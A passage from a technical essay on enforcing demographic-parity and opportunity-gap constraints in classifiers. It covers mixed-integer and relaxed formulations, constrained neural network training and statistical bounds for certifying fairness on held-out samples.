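Even with a perfect learner, the worst-case bounds are loose. With two groups and an accuracy setting of 0.01, the proof's limit is about 2.6 billion rounds to bring the part of the violation due to incomplete optimisation down to around 0.01. In practice, the algorithm checks after each round how close it is to an equilibrium and stops once it is close enough.

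The tolerance limits how far each group's selection rate can be from the overall rate. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias-reduction methods, the difference between two groups can therefore be up to twice the tolerance. For example, if two equally large groups have selection rates of 45 and 35 percent, each is 5 points from the overall rate, but the parity gap is 10 points.

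Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* that this approach cannot handle the false discovery rate, the share of selected people whose true label is negative. The classifier determines who is selected, so the metric's denominator changes during training. Their method replaces the comparison between groups with a lower and an upper limit on each group's rate, and solves a family of such problems.

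### Treating each decision as a variable

Mixed-integer programming can enforce the parity gap without a surrogate and return a single classifier. A large constant M links each person's score to the variable z_i, which must be 0 or 1:

$$f(x_i)\le M z_i, \qquad f(x_i)\ge -M(1-z_i)$$

The parity gap is then the average of z in group A minus the average in group B. A solver first allows each z_i to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower limit on the objective. It then picks a person i, solves one problem with z_i = 0 and another with z_i = 1, and keeps splitting each branch the same way. It can discard a branch once the branch's lower limit is worse than the objective value of a solution it has already found.

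The number of branches can become very large. *Fair and Accurate Regression* tested synthetic problems with 10 features and 15 to 100 people, comparing selection rates at 41 thresholds. With the formulation above, the solver examined 26 million subproblems on average, and after at most an hour its best solution and its lower bound were still 37 percent apart. A stronger formulation reduced these figures to 0.9 million subproblems and 5 percent. The paper calls solving problems with more than 100 people "a daunting task". The problem is much easier with a single threshold, and the solver found exact solutions within minutes for a sample of CelebA.

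Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, are more optimistic. They cite an estimate that solvers become about 22 percent more efficient each year on the same hardware, which would double their speed roughly every three and a half years. They train small, interpretable classifiers that must be fair to every combination of attributes, such as women over 60 of a particular ethnicity. Because writing out a constraint for every combination would be impractical, their method finds the most unfairly treated subgroup each time the solver proposes a classifier, and adds a constraint only if the unfairness toward it exceeds the limit. Fewer than ten constraints are often enough.

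One measure of the parity gap multiplies the difference between a subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population. This makes it less sensitive to noise in tiny samples, but a subgroup with 1 percent of the population can have a selection rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate and still score only 0.005.

### Relaxing the loss and the decision together

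The strong formulation in *Fair and Accurate Regression* also works without the branching, as a fast convex method. The ordinary relaxation lets a solver set everyone's z to ½ at no cost, but the stronger one makes such fractional decisions expensive. It treats a person with score s and decision z as a mixture of a "yes" with score s₁ ≥ 0 and a "no" with score s₀ ≤ 0. If ℓ is the loss, the person's contribution must be at least

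$$z\,\ell(s_1)+(1-z)\,\ell(s_0), \qquad\text{where}\quad z s_1+(1-z)s_0=s$$

A person with a positive label and a score of 2 has a logistic loss of 0.13. The lowest-loss way to combine this score with z = ½ is to mix scores of 4 and 0, which gives a loss of ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.69, or about 0.36. A solver can still return a fractional decision, but the loss is higher.

The relaxation is exact for a single person or a single feature. On the synthetic problems, its minimum was on average 17 percent below the best solution found, compared with 77 percent for the ordinary relaxation. On data about 20,649 law students, it took 56 seconds on average, compared with 1,417 seconds for a version of the reductions approach adapted to regression. But it is still a relaxation, and on the synthetic problems it was hard to bring the largest difference in selection rates below 0.07 with it. A second step, which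 adjusts one weight at a time and uses the true counts, reduced the difference further.

On CelebA, the paper compared its methods with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues and the hinge pair of Wu and colleagues. The exact solution had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity on the training data. With a modification, the strong relaxation did about as well on new data and reached levels of parity that neither convex surrogate could.

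### Scores that crowd the threshold

That modification addresses the best argument against enforcing the exact parity gap. According to the paper, models trained to enforce the exact gap tend to put several people's scores near zero, where small changes can flip decisions.

This happens because every "no" counts the same towards the gap, however far the score is below the threshold. Suppose the loss alone would give someone with a positive label a score of 2, but the fairness constraint requires a "no". The logistic loss is 1.31 at a score of −1 and only 0.69 just below the threshold of zero, so the optimiser puts the score just below zero. The paper proves a related result for its method, which adjusts one weight at a time. The best value for that weight either minimises the loss without regard to fairness or puts somebody's score exactly on a threshold.

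If 100 of the 1,000 people in group A have scores just below zero, and half of the similar people in a new sample have scores just above it, the group's selection rate rises by 5 points. Training on a surrogate such as the score itself doesn't encourage scores to stay this close to zero, because moving a score further after it has crossed zero still improves the surrogate. The paper attributes this advantage to the surrogates of Zafar and Wu. A less accurate measure of the gap on the training data can therefore lead to a classifier whose gap changes less on new data.

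The evidence is weaker than the argument. The paper reports that scores crowd near zero but not how many do, and it reports the same problem with approximate solutions. Cotter and colleagues' method also enforces true counts, but its test results on Adult were within 0.6 points of the requirement, possibly because its hinge gradients push scores past the threshold.

*Fair and Accurate Regression* addresses this problem by requiring similar selection rates at several thresholds on both sides of zero. Lowering someone's score from 2 to just below zero still leaves them above a threshold of −0.5, so it does not narrow the gap there. On new data from CelebA, training with many thresholds slightly outperformed the exact solution, although the test set had only 500 photographs.

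The extra thresholds also exclude some fair classifiers. In the converse version of the eight-person example, both groups have a selection rate of 50 percent at a threshold of zero, but at a threshold of 2, half of group A and nobody in group B would receive a "yes".

### What constrained neural networks constrain

Constrained training is already practical for neural networks. *Position* (2025) argues for using constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning. It lists two software libraries for constrained training, Cooper and TFCO, and an application to fairness across 100 subgroups. But the constrained quantity is often still a surrogate.

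In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) limited the difference between two groups' average losses, because the loss is continuous and selection rates are not. They used census data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict who earns more than $50,000, and compared white with non-white people. They measured the difference in selection rates, which by their formula is half the parity gap for two groups. The table shows averages over ten runs.

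| Training method | Difference, training data | Difference, test data | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.209 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.211 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.239 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.244 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.223 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.212 |

The switching subgradient method alternates between reducing the loss and reducing the violation. According to the paper's discussion of optimisation, it satisfied the loss constraint better than any other method, but its selection rates were as unequal as those of the unconstrained network. This result is hard to interpret because the paper later says that the same method favoured the loss over the constraints. Equal losses are also a separate fairness criterion, so the mismatch is not purely a relaxation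 error. The other constrained methods reduced the difference in selection rates on the training data by 13 to 22 percent, and all had a higher test error. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm with guarantees for this general setting.

Two other recent papers describe fairness as "guaranteed" or "exact", and both terms need careful reading. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer that changes a network's predictions as little as possible to bring the groups' averages within a set limit of each other, which was 0.05 in its synthetic regression experiments. The average prediction may be what matters in regression, but for yes-or-no decisions it would only be a surrogate. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) compares "exact" fairness with an approximate version on COMPAS. "Exact" means that the constraint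 is an equality without a tolerance, but the experiments still replace the indicators with sigmoids so that gradient descent works.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* puts strict constraints on a steep sigmoid or on a ramp with rounded corners, and reports that the limits on the true metrics then hold "to high accuracy". Its theorem limits the parity gap to e + γ, where γ is the surrogate's largest error for any person. The correct limit is e + 2γ, as given in the section on bounded surrogates, but the difference is small if γ is small.

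### How precisely a sample shows the gap

All these methods measure the gap on a sample. For a classifier that was fixed before anyone drew the sample, the standard error of the measured parity gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A}+\frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the selection rates. With rates of 50 and 30 percent and 300 people in each group, the standard error is 0.039. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval around the measured gap of 0.20 then runs from 0.12 to 0.28. The smaller group determines most of the precision. With 100 people in group B, the standard error stays above 0.045 even if group A has a million members.

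This interval relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor in small groups or when a selection rate is close to 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives a limit that holds for every sample size and every distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured gap differs from the population gap by at most

$$t=\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)\ln\frac2\delta}$$

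If a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the parity gap is at most 0.05, and the measured gap is 0.03, the margin t can be at most 0.02, which requires 9,223 people in each group. The normal approximation gives about 4,800 if both selection rates are near one half. Halving the margin requires four times as many people under either formula.

The opportunity gap is harder to measure because people with positive labels can be scarce. In the credit-default study by Song and colleagues, only 2.16 percent of the defaulters were under 25, or about 217 young defaulters compared with 9,800 older ones. The support vector machine without a penalty flagged 36 percent of all defaulters. If it flagged about the same share of each group, the standard error of the opportunity gap is 0.033.

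The reported gap at λ = 0.9 was 0.0015, with a 95 percent interval extending about 0.065 in both directions, so the data are compatible with a gap of 6 percentage points in favour of either group. Changing the decision for one young defaulter would move the measured gap by 0.0046, three times its reported size. Without a penalty, the gap was 0.127, almost four standard errors from zero. The study is good evidence that the original disparity was real, but it cannot show that the remaining disparity is as small as 0.0015.

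Choosing λ on the same predictions also makes the gap look smaller than it is. The measured gap passed through zero as λ increased, so a fine enough grid would always contain a λ with a tiny measured gap, even if noise had shifted the whole curve by several points.

We can correct for this by requiring the margin to hold for all K candidates at once, which replaces 2/δ in Hoeffding's formula with 2K/δ. If we treat the predictions from the five folds as coming from one classifier, the margin is 0.093 for a value of λ chosen in advance. With 20 candidates, the margin would be 0.125, about the size of the original gap.

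### Guarantees from training data and from held-out data

A method can account for sampling error during training, but only by loosening its fairness constraints considerably. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* adds slack to its constraints and proves that the population gap is then close to the target for any classifier in the family. With two groups and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem requires a slack of at least 0.15 for a group of 1,000 people in a sample of 10,000, and more for more flexible families of classifiers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.045 for a single finished classifier on a separate test sample of the same composition. The theorem's bound is looser because it has to cover every classifier that training might have returned.

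Other methods keep the classifier's scores and choose the thresholds on held-out data. Song and colleagues cite FaiREE, a 2023 method by Li, Zou and Zhang with a guarantee that holds for finite samples and any distribution. Such guarantees can use the ranks of the scores. Suppose we draw 999 new people from a group and set its threshold at the 300th-highest score. The share of the population above that threshold is then 30 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, however the scores are distributed, as long as there are no ties. If we do the same in a second group, the parity gap has a 95 percent chance of being within about 4 points of zero.

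A method can calculate this probability for many pairs of thresholds, keep the pairs that meet the fairness limit with enough confidence, and choose the most accurate of them. For the opportunity gap, it would rank only people with positive labels. The 217 young defaulters would still be too few to guarantee a gap much below 0.065. Separate thresholds also require knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which the law may forbid.

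A held-out test works with any training method, including one that uses a poor surrogate. The developer sets aside a random sample and finishes all training and tuning without it. The developer then counts the classifier's decisions on the sample and adds the margin t to the size of the measured gap. If the total is within the tolerance, the test certifies, at the chosen confidence level, that the population gap is too. The result applies only to that classifier with that threshold, so retraining or moving the threshold requires a new test. Reusing the sample to choose among classifiers requires the correction for several candidates. For a randomised classifier, the test covers the average over its random choices.

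The certificate also assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the test sample. If many scores lie just above or below zero, a slight change in the applicants or in how their features are recorded can flip many decisions. Reporting the share of test scores close to zero, along with the gap, would reveal this risk.
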